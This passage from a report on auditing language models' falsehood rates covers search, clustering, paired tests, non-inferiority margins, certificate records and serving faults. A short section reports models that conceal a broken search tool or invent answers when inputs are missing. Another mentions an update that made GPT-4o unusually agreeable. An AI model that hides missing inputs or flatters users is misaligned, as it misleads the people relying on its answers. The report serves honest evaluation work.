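| GPT-5-thinking | LongFact, objects | OpenAI | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking | FActScore, biographies | OpenAI | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | LongFact, concepts | OpenAI | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o3 | LongFact, objects | OpenAI | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| o3 | FActScore, biographies | OpenAI | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Four domains | *HalluHard* | 53.8% | 38.2% |
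| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four domains | *HalluHard* | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered every rate in the table by about a quarter to three-quarters. It helped most with biographies, probably because they contain many dates and places that a model has only partly memorized.

OpenAI's rates are the percentage of claims that are false. If each answer makes ten claims and 1% of all claims are false, anywhere from 1% to 10% of answers contain a falsehood. Another weakness is that the grader searches the web, as the audited model does, so both can rely on the same false page, and the falsehood then counts as true. For a related test on real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that a grader with web access agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more of the real errors than the humans did.

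The *HalluHard* rates differ from falsehood rates because a true claim with a bad citation fails and a false claim copied correctly from its source passes. On the research questions, search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a wrong or non-existent reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT's. *HalluHard* attributes some of these failures to papers that exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT cited research papers more often than Claude, which relied more on encyclopaedias, so GPT may have had more trouble reading its sources.

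Citations are also error-prone without search. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* describes an outside researcher's test in which GPT-5, without internet access, got 39% of its citations wrong.

The averages hide large differences between domains. Search cut Opus 4.5's rate on medical guidelines from 85.6% to 29.2%, but its rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Both increases could be due to chance. The legal comparison used at most 1,500 claims per configuration, so the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 percentage points if the claims were independent. It is probably larger, because the claims came from only 100 opening questions. Even so, an auditor can't assume that search helps in every field.

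The largest measured effect is on SimpleQA's short factual questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking answered 40% of them falsely without the web. *HalluHard* cites an accuracy of 95.1% with search, which leaves at most 4.9% false. The way OpenAI built SimpleQA exaggerates this difference. According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), people wrote the questions and answers while browsing the web, and each question had to get a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. The questions are therefore unusually hard to answer from memory and unusually likely to have an answer online.

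Errors in the answer key also matter more once search has removed most of the model's own errors. *HalluHard* cites an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. Those questions could account for only a small part of a 40% falsehood rate, but more than half of a 4.9% rate.

### Comparisons that change something else

Other published figures are harder to use. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five domains, including law, finance and current news. This is probably a share of claims. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports that the model hallucinated in 0.8% of claims, but that 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. If a certificate set a 4% limit, the model would pass on the claim rate and fail on the response rate.

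Search may also change how models rank. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays Mashable's reading of OpenAI's charts, gives rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, apparently without browsing. AIgazine's figures for responses with a major error are, in the same order, 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, apparently with browsing. If both sets count the same thing, GPT-5.1 was better than GPT-5 without search and worse with it. These numbers are second-hand, so they justify testing both settings but not choosing between the models.

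VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* reports that, in an OpenAI test on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, the new model hallucinated 26.8% less than its predecessor with web access and 19.7% less without it. Both figures are relative reductions from an old model to a new one, so they don't measure the effect of search itself. Encarnación and colleagues measured that effect by switching search on and off in the same model.

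Google DeepMind's FACTS suite (2025) tests factual recall and search in separate benchmarks. These differ in their questions as well as their tools, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of search. To measure that effect, the auditor has to give the same model the same prompts and change only the search setting.

### When the search tool fails

A deployed model's search tool is sometimes unavailable, and the falsehood rate then depends on whether the model acknowledges this. OpenAI tested this by asking questions that required browsing while the browsing tool was broken. o3 gave a deceptive response in 61% of cases and GPT-5-thinking in 11%. In a later version of the test, GPT-5.2 Thinking did so in 9.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge a missing search tool ten times as often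 as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran that comparison without the instructions its products normally use to discourage such behaviour, so the rates in those products may be lower.

If search fails on 5% of requests, a model that conceals 61% of the failures will do so in about 3% of all its responses, and a model that conceals 11% will do so in about 0.6%. Some of these answers will be true by luck, but the difference between the two models could easily decide the result of an audit with a 4% limit.

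A deployer's instructions can make a model more likely to conceal that an input is missing. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, GPT-5.2 Thinking made up an answer in 54% of cases under lenient output rules and in 88.8% under strict ones, such as an instruction to output only an integer. A strict format might have the same effect when a search fails, since it leaves the model no room to report the failure. Auditors can test this by switching off the search tool for a sample of prompts while keeping the product's system prompt. They should report the result separately from the falsehood rate, unless they also know how often search fails in normal use.

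These tests cover only failures that the model can detect. A search that returns ten irrelevant or outdated pages produces no error message.

### Audits of assistants with live search

Audits that use news questions test retrieval most severely, because the answers are too recent to be in the training data. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports how accurately six commercial chatbots answered questions about current news. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* appears to describe the same audit. Researchers tested the chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026 with questions based on BBC News reports in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The chatbots were Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, all with web search.

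This design can measure how well those models handled fresh news in six languages during those two weeks. Because every condition included search, the results don't isolate how much search contributed. They are also a poor guide to performance on questions whose answers have been online for years. Several questions may depend on the same news report, in which case it makes sense to cluster them by report.

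A product name may cover several models. According to OpenAI's system card, when GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each request, and it switched to smaller versions once a user reached a usage limit. An auditor who puts thousands of questions through one account could therefore test mostly the smaller versions without noticing. Spreading the questions over several accounts and days would reduce this risk.

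An audit of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, raised similar problems. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports the main result, which was based on SimpleQA questions. A Google spokesperson objected that one AI had graded another, that the benchmark contains errors and that its questions are unlike real searches.

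The objection to the questions is sound because, like NPR's questions about propaganda, they were not a sample of ordinary use. Errors affect an estimated 3% of the benchmark's questions, which could explain some of the roughly 10% of wrong answers but not most of them. Using an AI grader is the least serious of the three problems because short answers with a fixed key are comparatively easy to grade. The Decoder adds that Google's search was probably running a less capable "Flash" version of Gemini 3 at the time. Auditors of a consumer product usually can't choose the version, so their results describe the product as it was on the test dates.

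### Sources and dates as clusters

When a model uses search, one bad page can produce false answers to several prompts. In the invented audit, six prompts produced ten false answers each, or 60 of the 120 falsehoods. Suppose the model had used search and all 60 came from the same outdated page about fees. Correcting that page would lower the falsehood rate from 3% to 1.5%. If it stayed uncorrected and a second page went out of date, causing ten false answers to each of six other prompts, the rate would rise to 4.5%.

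Whether the auditor has to treat the page as a cluster depends on the period the certificate covers. If it covers only the days of the audit, the outdated page is a fixed part of the configuration, and an auditor who drew the prompts independently can cluster by prompt, as with the independently drawn questions about drug doses. If it also covers the following months, pages will go out of date or be corrected during that time. Which pages were wrong during the audit is then partly chance, and because that chance affects every prompt that depends on the same page, the auditor has to cluster by page.

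If the six prompts form one cluster and each of the other prompts relies on a different page, accounting for clustering raises the standard error from 0.68 to 1.5 percentage points and the interval's upper bound from 4.1% to 5.5%. This bound is still rough because half of the falsehoods come from a single cluster.

Grouping answers by page is harder than grouping them by prompt because one answer may cite several pages, and repeated answers to a prompt may use different ones. The auditor can assign each answer, true or false, to the page on which the graded claim depends. Grouping only the false answers would bias the calculation. Grouping by website is usually too broad, since an error on one Wikipedia page is weak evidence of errors on another.

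If answers to the same prompt can draw on different pages, and answers to different prompts can draw on the same page, the auditor can add the variance clustered by prompt to the variance clustered by page, then subtract the variance clustered by prompt-page combination. The subtraction avoids double-counting the correlation between answers that share both a prompt and a page.

A bad source can also persist through a conversation without another search. *HalluHard* found that 3% to 20% of incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns, so errors in the same conversation still belong to one cluster.

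The date of an audit can affect its result because search is sometimes unavailable. Suppose a model answers 2% of questions falsely when search works and 12% when it doesn't, and search is down on one day in ten. The long-run rate is 3%, but a single-day audit will usually find about 2%, and occasionally about 12%, however many prompts it uses. A ten-day audit may include one outage, but that is little evidence of how often outages happen. If the provider publishes a record of past outages, the auditor can measure the rates with and without search separately and weight them by how often each condition occurs.

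### Live search and frozen snapshots

Nobody can exactly repeat an audit that uses live search, even with the model and its random draws fixed, because pages, indexes and rankings change. An exact repeat requires stored search results, and the simplest method is to save the queries and returned text for each answer, then supply the same text again. This works only if the model sends the same queries, because a reworded query has no stored result.

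One solution is for the auditor to give the model the saved pages with each prompt, which tests only how it uses them. The other is to build a frozen snapshot, a fixed collection of pages with its own search engine that the model can query freely. A snapshot also tests when the model searches and what it searches for, but it will rank pages differently from the deployed product unless the provider supplies the same engine.

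Saved search results help auditors find why a falsehood rate changed. Suppose a live audit finds a rate of 3% in March and 4.2% in June. If the June model has a rate of 3.1% on the pages saved in March, the increase probably came from the search results rather than the model, provided that 4.2% differs from the other two rates by more than sampling error. Two live audits alone can't separate these causes. Auditors can also use saved results to give competing models the same evidence, and can insert a false page to see which models repeat its claims.

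The main weakness of a snapshot is that it goes out of date. If the housing benefit changes again, a model that reports the old amount from the snapshot will be wrong today, even though that amount was correct on the snapshot date. The auditor therefore has to tell the model the snapshot date and grade its answers against the facts on that date. A snapshot also misses outages, newly published falsehoods and changes in ranking, all of which affect real users.

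If the questions in a live test are public, the model may find the answer key. In a browsing test on laboratory protocols, OpenAI blocked a list of websites and used a classifier to look for suspicious browsing. An auditor can do the same, but blocking a site that users' answers would normally rely on also changes the configuration. Keeping the questions private until after the audit avoids this problem.

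An auditor certifying a product with live search should measure its falsehood rate in live tests over several days, since people will use the product with live search. The auditor should save the queries, the retrieved text and the time of each search. Some services show only the pages that an answer cites, not everything the model received, so the auditor may have to ask the provider for access to the rest before the audit starts.

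## Testing whether two configurations differ

If a model has a measured falsehood rate of 3% in one configuration and 3.5% in another, the difference may be due to chance. The comparison is much more precise when both configurations answer the same prompts.

### Giving both configurations the same prompts

Suppose the auditor adds an instruction to be brief and runs the 400 prompts of the invented audit ten times each again. The model now gives 140 false answers instead of 120, or 3.5%. For each prompt, the auditor subtracts the old falsehood rate from the new one. A prompt with three false answers before and five now has a difference of 20 points. Most prompts produced no falsehoods either time, so their difference is zero. The 400 differences average 0.5 points. If their standard deviation is 12 points, the standard error is

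12/√400 = 0.6 points

and the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.7 points. With separate prompts for each configuration, the standard error would be 1.0 and the interval would run from −1.5 to 2.5. Miller gives a formula that explains the gain:

SE(difference) = √[SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)]

Here r is the correlation between the two configurations' scores across prompts. Prompts that are hard for both configurations largely cancel out, as they do in comparisons between models. In the example, r is about 0.64. If it were 0.9, the standard error would be only 0.32. Which prompts are hard probably varies less between two configurations of one model than between two models.

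When the two sets of scores vary equally and their correlation r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller gives the reduction as a third through an arithmetic error, so a later example based on that figure uses 969 questions when about 727 would be enough.

If each configuration answers each prompt only once, the exact McNemar test serves the same purpose, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses it for answers to the same items. It counts only the prompts on which one configuration's answer is true and the other's is false. Suppose 9 of 400 prompts get a false answer in both configurations, 12 only with the brevity instruction and 3 only without it. If the instruction made no difference, the 15 disagreements would split like coin tosses, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would be 3.5%. An auditor who compared the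 21 falsehoods with the instruction to the 12 without it, as if they came from separate prompts, would get about 11% and miss the difference.

Pairing removes only the variation that the two configurations share, so the auditor should alternate them over the same days and have the same grader judge both.

### Why the ordinary design effect misleads here

Treating all 8,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.40 points for the difference. An auditor who remembers the design effect of 6.4 might multiply this by √6.4 and get 1.0. But the design effect allows for the luck of drawing hard or easy prompts, and both configurations had the same luck. When every prompt runs m times in each configuration, the right factor for the variance is approximately

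1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρ(AB)

where ρ(AB) is the correlation between an answer from one configuration and an answer to the same prompt from the other. If the new setting leaves every prompt's risk unchanged, ρ(AB) equals ρ and the factor shrinks to 1 − ρ, or 0.4. The standard error is then 0.25 points, smaller than if all answers were independent, so the ordinary design effect corrects in the wrong direction. Żatuchin makes this point about comparing chatbots that all answered the same prompts, and tests their differences by shuffling the results within each prompt 20,000 times.

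Usually, though, a setting affects some prompts more than others, and these differences don't cancel. In the example with the brevity instruction, the factor is about 2.3, so the simple formula gives an interval that is too narrow and the design effect gives one that is too wide. An interval based on the standard deviation of the prompt-level differences has the right width in either situation and doesn't require an estimate of ρ. Shuffling answers within prompts tests only whether the configurations differ on the prompts in the list, because it doesn't account for how the setting would have affected another sample of prompts.

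Żatuchin's comparison of nine questions in English and in a local language shows how much the choice of unit matters. The chatbots named an individual professional in 36.7% of the English responses and 15.6% of the local-language ones. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times if all 360 responses were independent, but the probability is 9.5% when the nine pairs of questions are the units. If prompts come from shared documents, the auditor should calculate the clustered standard error from the differences, with the document as the cluster.

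### Non-inferiority

The interval from −0.7 to 1.7 points includes zero, so the audit has not shown that the brevity instruction changes the falsehood rate. An increase of 1.5 points is also compatible with the data, so the instruction could still be harmful. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against reading a non-significant result as equivalence, because a small study can produce one even when the two methods are very different.

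To show that two configurations are equivalent, the auditor has to choose a margin, the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. The whole confidence interval for the difference must lie between minus and plus that margin. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) explains that tests at the 5% level need a 90% interval, because the auditor tests each end of the margin separately. Here that interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5 points, so the auditor can't conclude that the configurations are equivalent within 1 point.

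A deployer who wants to add the brevity instruction won't object if it lowers the falsehood rate. Non-inferiority testing therefore checks only for an increase, and the instruction passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound on that increase is below the margin. In the example, the bound is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.6, or 1.49 points, so the instruction fails with a margin of 1 point. If both configurations had produced 120 falsehoods with the same standard error, the bound would have been 0.99 points and the instruction would just have passed. For an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs about 890 prompts if there is truly no difference and about 3,560 if the instruction truly adds half a point.

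The original result would have passed with a margin of 1.5 points, so the auditor must fix the margin before seeing the data. Reasonable margins vary widely. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The trial used a margin of 8 percentage points and found a difference of 0.1, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points and declared the two languages equivalent for 12 models, although four of them showed detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. A 10-point margin, like the 5-point margin in *M-GATE*, is far too wide for a certificate.

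A configuration can also pass such a test and still exceed the limit. If the old configuration has a rate of 3.5% and the new one is up to one percentage point worse, the new rate could be 4.5%, so a certificate for the new configuration needs its own upper bound. If a deployer makes several changes in a row, each new configuration should be compared with the one the auditor originally certified, because five changes that each add half a point could all pass against their immediate predecessors.

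### One setting at a time or all combinations

Auditors often have several settings to check. The simplest plan changes one at a time and leaves the rest at their defaults, but it misses interactions, in which the effect of one setting depends on another. Suppose the true falsehood rates are these:

| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| No brevity instruction | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Brevity instruction | 3.5% | 5.0% |

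An auditor who starts from the top left and changes one setting at a time finds that brevity adds half a percentage point and search removes one. Adding the two effects predicts a rate of 2.5% with both, but the auditor never tests that combination. Its true rate is 5%, perhaps because a model that must be brief repeats the first search result without mentioning that other results contradict it.

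A factorial design tests every combination of settings. The interaction is the effect of brevity with search on (3 points) minus its effect with search off (0.5 points), or 2.5 points. If each effect has a standard error of 0.6 points and their errors are uncorrelated, the interaction has a standard error of 0.85 points and a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 4.2. The same answers also give the average effect of brevity across both search settings, with a standard error of 0.42 points.

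Interactions also occur in practice. In the comparison by Encarnación and colleagues, ChatGPT's website was less accurate than the API when search was off, but more accurate on one benchmark when search was on. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on questions from the knowledge test MMLU after making pairs of small changes to them, such as typos and extra quotation marks. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone, and the effect depended on the order of the changes.

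Three on/off settings have eight combinations, so asking 400 prompts once in each takes 3,200 answers, fewer than in the original audit. Six settings have 64 combinations. Testing a well-chosen half of them is enough to separate the effects of single settings and pairs, as long as interactions among four or more settings are negligible.

### Which settings account for the variance

A pilot can show which factors to include in such a design. Wang cites three 2026 studies that divide the variance of scores among more sources than questions and runs. One of them, *Brittlebench* by Romanou and colleagues, separates question difficulty from the effect of small changes in wording. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, difficulty accounted for most of the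 variance. *Brittlebench* ran each version of a question only once, so its figures for wording include random variation between runs and are upper bounds.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten versions of the prompt and running each 100 times. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied safety verdicts by three AI judges and multiple-choice answers by three models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from several providers scored the same texts.

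| Study | Score | Questions or texts | Prompt wording | Model or judge | Runs | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues | Originality of ideas | One task only | 36% | 41% | 11% | 12% |
| Haase and colleagues | Number of ideas | One task only | 4% | 51% | 34% | 11% |
| Messing | Safety verdicts | 21% | Under 0.5% | 44% | Under 0.5% | 29% |
| Messing | MMLU answers | 80% | 3% | 7% | Under 1% | 11% |
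| *Same Text, Different Numbers* | Ratings of texts | 34% | Not separated | 33% | In the next column | 32% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Messing's percentages describe the variance of an average score, which excludes most of the variation between runs, whereas those of Haase and colleagues describe the variance of single responses. The percentages also depend on which prompt versions a study includes. Messing left out one MMLU prompt that didn't ask for a letter, because the software cut off many of the replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 3% to 70%.

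A small share can still matter for a certificate. Accuracy across Messing's four remaining prompts ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and this 1.4-point difference is larger than the gap between the invented audit's estimate and its limit. The large share due to judges is a reason to use several graders and check them against human verdicts. A grader that is equally strict with both configurations distorts the difference between their rates much less than either rate. But a grader that is more lenient with short answers will bias any test of a brevity instruction.

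### Every configuration, the average or an untested one

An auditor who has tested several configurations can make three claims about them, and each needs its own test. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) draws similar distinctions when it compares two systems on each test set, on average across the sets, and on a new set.

To claim that every listed configuration is below 4%, the auditor calculates the usual one-sided 95% upper bound for each and issues the certificate only if all the bounds are below 4%. The individual tests don't need to be stricter to account for the number of configurations. If one configuration is at or above 4%, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is also at most 5%. However, good models fail more often. If five configurations each have an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all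 five pass only 33% of the time. Shared prompts correlate the results and raise this figure.

A claim about the average needs weights that reflect how people use the model. In the brevity example, if 30% of use has neither setting, 50% has search only, 10% has brevity only and 10% has both, the average rate is 2.75%. The auditor calculates this weighted average for each prompt, then computes one interval from the 400 results. The average can pass even though one combination has a rate of 5%.

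Claims about untested configurations require a random sample of configurations, and the sample's size limits their precision. Suppose an auditor draws ten system prompts at random from those in use and finds rates that average 3%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Even if the auditor knew each rate exactly, the 95% upper bound would be 3.5% for the average over all system prompts and 4.5% for a single new one, assuming that the rates follow a bell curve. Testing 100 system prompts would lower the second bound only to 4.3%, because the rates differ between deployments. Without the bell curve assumption, ten passes show only that fewer than 26% of deployments exceed the limit, the same bound that ten true answers to one prompt would give for its rate of false answers.

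More prompts or answers can't replace more configurations. Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, to test whether 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt wording contained the average over three judges and five wordings. With 2,000 matches, they did so only 78% of the time. They contained the average more often with 100 matches, because a larger sample narrows the interval around a single configuration's result.

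Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, using results for 17 models under six harnesses (the software that supplies an agent's instructions and tools). Of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, four had published intervals that did not overlap. After Messing allowed for differences between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Certifying the best of several

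A developer might test ten configurations and ask for a certificate for the one with the lowest measured falsehood rate. That measurement is probably below the configuration's true rate, because chance probably helped it come out lowest. If all ten have the same true rate and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest estimate will on average be 1.54 standard errors below the true rate. In the invented audit, if each configuration had separate prompts and a true rate of 3%, the lowest estimate would average about 2%. Using the same prompts for all ten reduces this bias, because an easy set of prompts lowers all the estimates equally. If the difference between any two estimates then has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, the lowest would average about 2.35%.

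The risk of a wrong certificate also rises. If ten configurations all have a true rate of exactly 4% and each, tested on its own prompts, has a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 40% of the time. Requiring every configuration to pass, by contrast, needs no correction.

Messing calculates how much this could inflate scores on Chatbot Arena, where Meta reportedly tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 before launch. Submitting 27 equally good versions and publishing only the best would add about 45 points to the rating with human votes on the matches studied, and 56 with a single AI judge and prompt. Averaging over three AI judges and five prompts would reduce the 56 to 32. With as many votes as a model typically has at launch, the gain would fall to 10 points with human voting but only to 41 with the single judge, because extra matches don't remove one judge's peculiarities.

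The safest remedy is to choose the configuration with one set of prompts and certify it with another. If the auditor has no new prompts, they can instead divide the 5% risk by the number of configurations. For ten configurations, this raises the multiplier in the upper bound from 1.645 to 2.576. The number must include every configuration the developer tried on those prompts, including any it did not report.

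## What the certificate must record and when it lapses

A hospital that relies on a certificate needs to know whether the model it uses is the one the auditor tested. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split any safety claim about a hosted model into two parts. The first is that some configuration had a certain property when the evaluator tested it. The second is that people who later use the same model name will reach that configuration. The statistics so far support only the first. To support the second, the auditor must describe the configuration well enough for others to recognise it, and must state which changes end the certificate.

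### Which settings to fix

The auditor can fix a setting, test it over a range, or only record it. Any change to a fixed setting ends the certificate. If a setting has a tested range, the certificate covers the values tested. A change to a setting that is only recorded has no formal effect, but the record may help explain a later difference in results. A setting should be fixed if changing it could plausibly push the falsehood rate over the limit and if somebody can tell when it changes.

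| Setting | Why it matters | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A provider can put a new model behind an old name | Fixed: dated version, or a hash of the weights |
| Provider and endpoint | Providers can serve the same model differently | Fixed |
| Numerical precision | Storing the weights in fewer bits changes token probabilities | Fixed |
| Serving software and hardware | They affect rounding and can contain bugs | Recorded only |
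| Temperature and top-p | Either can raise or lower the falsehood rate | Tested range |
| Reasoning effort | Its effect differs between models and tasks | Tested levels |
| System prompt | It affects guessing, abstaining and the length of answers | Fixed, with the full text, or a tested set |
| Retrieval | It supplies both new facts and new errors | Search engine and on/off setting fixed, index date recorded |
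| Tools and permissions | A model that can open whole pages has more evidence than one that sees extracts | Fixed |
| Session length and memory | Early errors can spread to later answers, and stored notes add to the prompt | Tested range |
| Safety filters | They turn some answers into refusals | On/off setting fixed, version recorded |
| Grader and its instructions | A stricter grader finds more falsehoods | Fixed for every retest |
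| Dates, region and account type | Providers can serve different users differently | Recorded only |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file produces a different string. Anyone with the weights of an open model can therefore check whether they have the certified version. Users of a closed model have to rely on the provider's dated version name.

Certifying a tested range also assumes that rates within it lie between the results at its ends. An auditor who tests temperatures of 0.3 and 1 doesn't know that this is true at 0.6. Checking with a third test near the middle takes little extra work.

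Official guidance covers many of these fields. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording the model version, provider, sampling settings, reasoning effort, prompt templates and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends keeping the exact version of the evaluation code and full logs of the model's answers and any AI grader's verdicts. Nine countries and the European Union developed the guidance for outside evaluators. It does not cover evaluations of agents that use tools, so an auditor of a product with search has to add the fields for retrieval and permissions.

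### Statistical fields and reporting templates

Kaur's July 2026 template for tests of harmful output contains most of the statistical fields that a truthfulness certificate needs. They include the unit of analysis, exact numbers of trials and harmful outputs, answers per prompt, ρ, the effective sample size and an upper bound that accounts for clustering. None of the template's 22 fields is for an expiry date. It also has no fields for the model version, temperature or system prompt, although Kaur points out that a different sampling protocol can change the measured rate even when the model stays the same.

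The template also includes the uncorrected Clopper-Pearson bound. For the 4,000 answers in the invented audit, that bound is 3.5%, which is below the limit. A hurried reader could easily rely on that figure, so the certificate should show only the bound that decides the result and put the uncorrected one in an appendix.

A truthfulness certificate also needs the numbers of abstentions and refusals, and the number of false answers for each prompt.

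The closest thing to an American government standard is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a set of voluntary practices that is still a draft. NIST released it on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. The International Network still linked to that draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early October.

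Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes practices that matter for a certificate. The draft asks evaluators to document their settings, to allow for variation from both the sampled answers and the choice of questions, and to qualify their claims. It suggests publishing results for individual questions and treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. It warns that an analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format.

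The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because one model can fail on the same tasks every time while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time. This difference matters to developers who want to correct faults, but it matters less for a certificate that covers only the average falsehood rate.

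### The invented audit as a completed record

The record below fills in the fields for the invented audit. The details of the configuration are made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Not certified, because the upper bound exceeds the limit |
| Claim tested | Fewer than 4% of answers are false, with 95% confidence |
| Population | Questions that users sent to the service in May 2026 |
| Model | Model A, version of June 1, 2026 |
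| Provider and endpoint | Developer's own API, European endpoint |
| Precision and software | 16-bit weights according to the developer, software version undisclosed |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, top-p 1 |
| Reasoning effort | Medium |
| System prompt | Developer's default, full text attached |
| Search, tools and memory | Off |
| Session length | One question |
| Safety filters | On, version undisclosed |
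| Grading | Two people per answer, instructions version 2 |
| Dates | September 1–10, 2026, each prompt once a day |
| Prompts | 400, drawn individually at random |
| Answers | 4,000, ten per prompt |
| Abstentions and refusals | 0 |
| False answers | 120 (3.0%), from 26 prompts |
| Clustering unit | Prompt, 400 clusters |
| ρ | 0.6, estimated from the answers |
| Design effect | 6.4 |
| Effective sample size | 625 |
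| Upper bound | 4.4%, by the Korn-Graubard method, chosen in advance |
| Configurations tried on these prompts | 1 |
| Attachments | All answers and verdicts, and the number of false answers per prompt |

"Not certified" means only that this audit hasn't shown a rate below 4%, not that the true rate is above it.

Auditors should publish failures as well as passes. If five auditors independently test a model whose true rate is exactly 4%, and each has a 5% chance of passing it, there is a 23% chance that at least one does. A buyer who sees only that certificate cannot know about the other four audits.

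### One exact configuration or a broad range

A certificate for a single configuration is comparatively cheap, and a buyer can check whether a product matches it. It works well for a ministry's chatbot that always runs with the same system prompt, search tool and temperature, since almost all its users get the certified configuration. For a general-purpose model, it may describe a configuration that no user encounters, because deployers choose their own system prompts and tools. A developer could also propose the configuration that makes its model look best.

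A broad certificate is more useful to these deployers, many of whom can't afford their own audit, but it needs far more testing. In the earlier sample-size plan, 1,900 prompts with two answers each give a model with a true rate of 3% an 80% chance of passing. This costs 20,900 units, where one unit is the cost of one more answer. Suppose the certificate must cover two temperatures, two levels of reasoning effort and three system prompts, which make 12 combinations. The auditor can reuse the prompts, so testing all 12 costs 62,700 units, three times as much.

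However, the model now has to pass 12 tests instead of one. If the results were independent, keeping an 80% chance of passing all 12 would require more than twice as many prompts and raise the cost to about 141,000, nearly seven times that of the single configuration. The actual cost would be lower because the tests share prompts, so their results tend to agree.

The exact certificate is better for a finished product. For a general-purpose model, the auditor could certify the default configuration and a short list of tested alternatives, publishing a separate upper bound for each. A deployer can then find the entry closest to its own product, or commission a test if none is close.

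### How the served model can come to differ

Even a dated model name doesn't guarantee that the served configuration stays the same. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the model kept the same general name, so users couldn't tell which version they had. A certificate for "GPT-4o" would have appeared to cover both versions, even though their falsehood rates may well have differed. Routing has a similar effect, for example, when ChatGPT switches between larger and smaller models under one product name.

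Faults in the serving system can also change answers when the developer hasn't altered the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025:

- From August 5, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how the company distributed requests made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
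- From August 25, a configuration error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- A change deployed at about the same time triggered a compiler bug that could make the most probable token disappear from consideration. The bug depended on details such as the batch size, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

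Anthropic had found a related fault in December 2024. At temperature 0, its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, so greedy decoding picked a less probable one.

The postmortem doesn't report falsehood rates, but to see how the first fault could affect a certificate, suppose a model answers 3% of questions falsely on the right servers and 10% on the wrong ones. The overall rate is 3.06% when 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and rises to 4.1%, above the limit, when 16% are. In the invented audit, the increase would add four or five falsehoods to a day's usual 12, too few for the comparison between days to detect reliably. Some users would get false answers much more often than average, because Anthropic's routing tended to send follow-up requests to the same wrong server.

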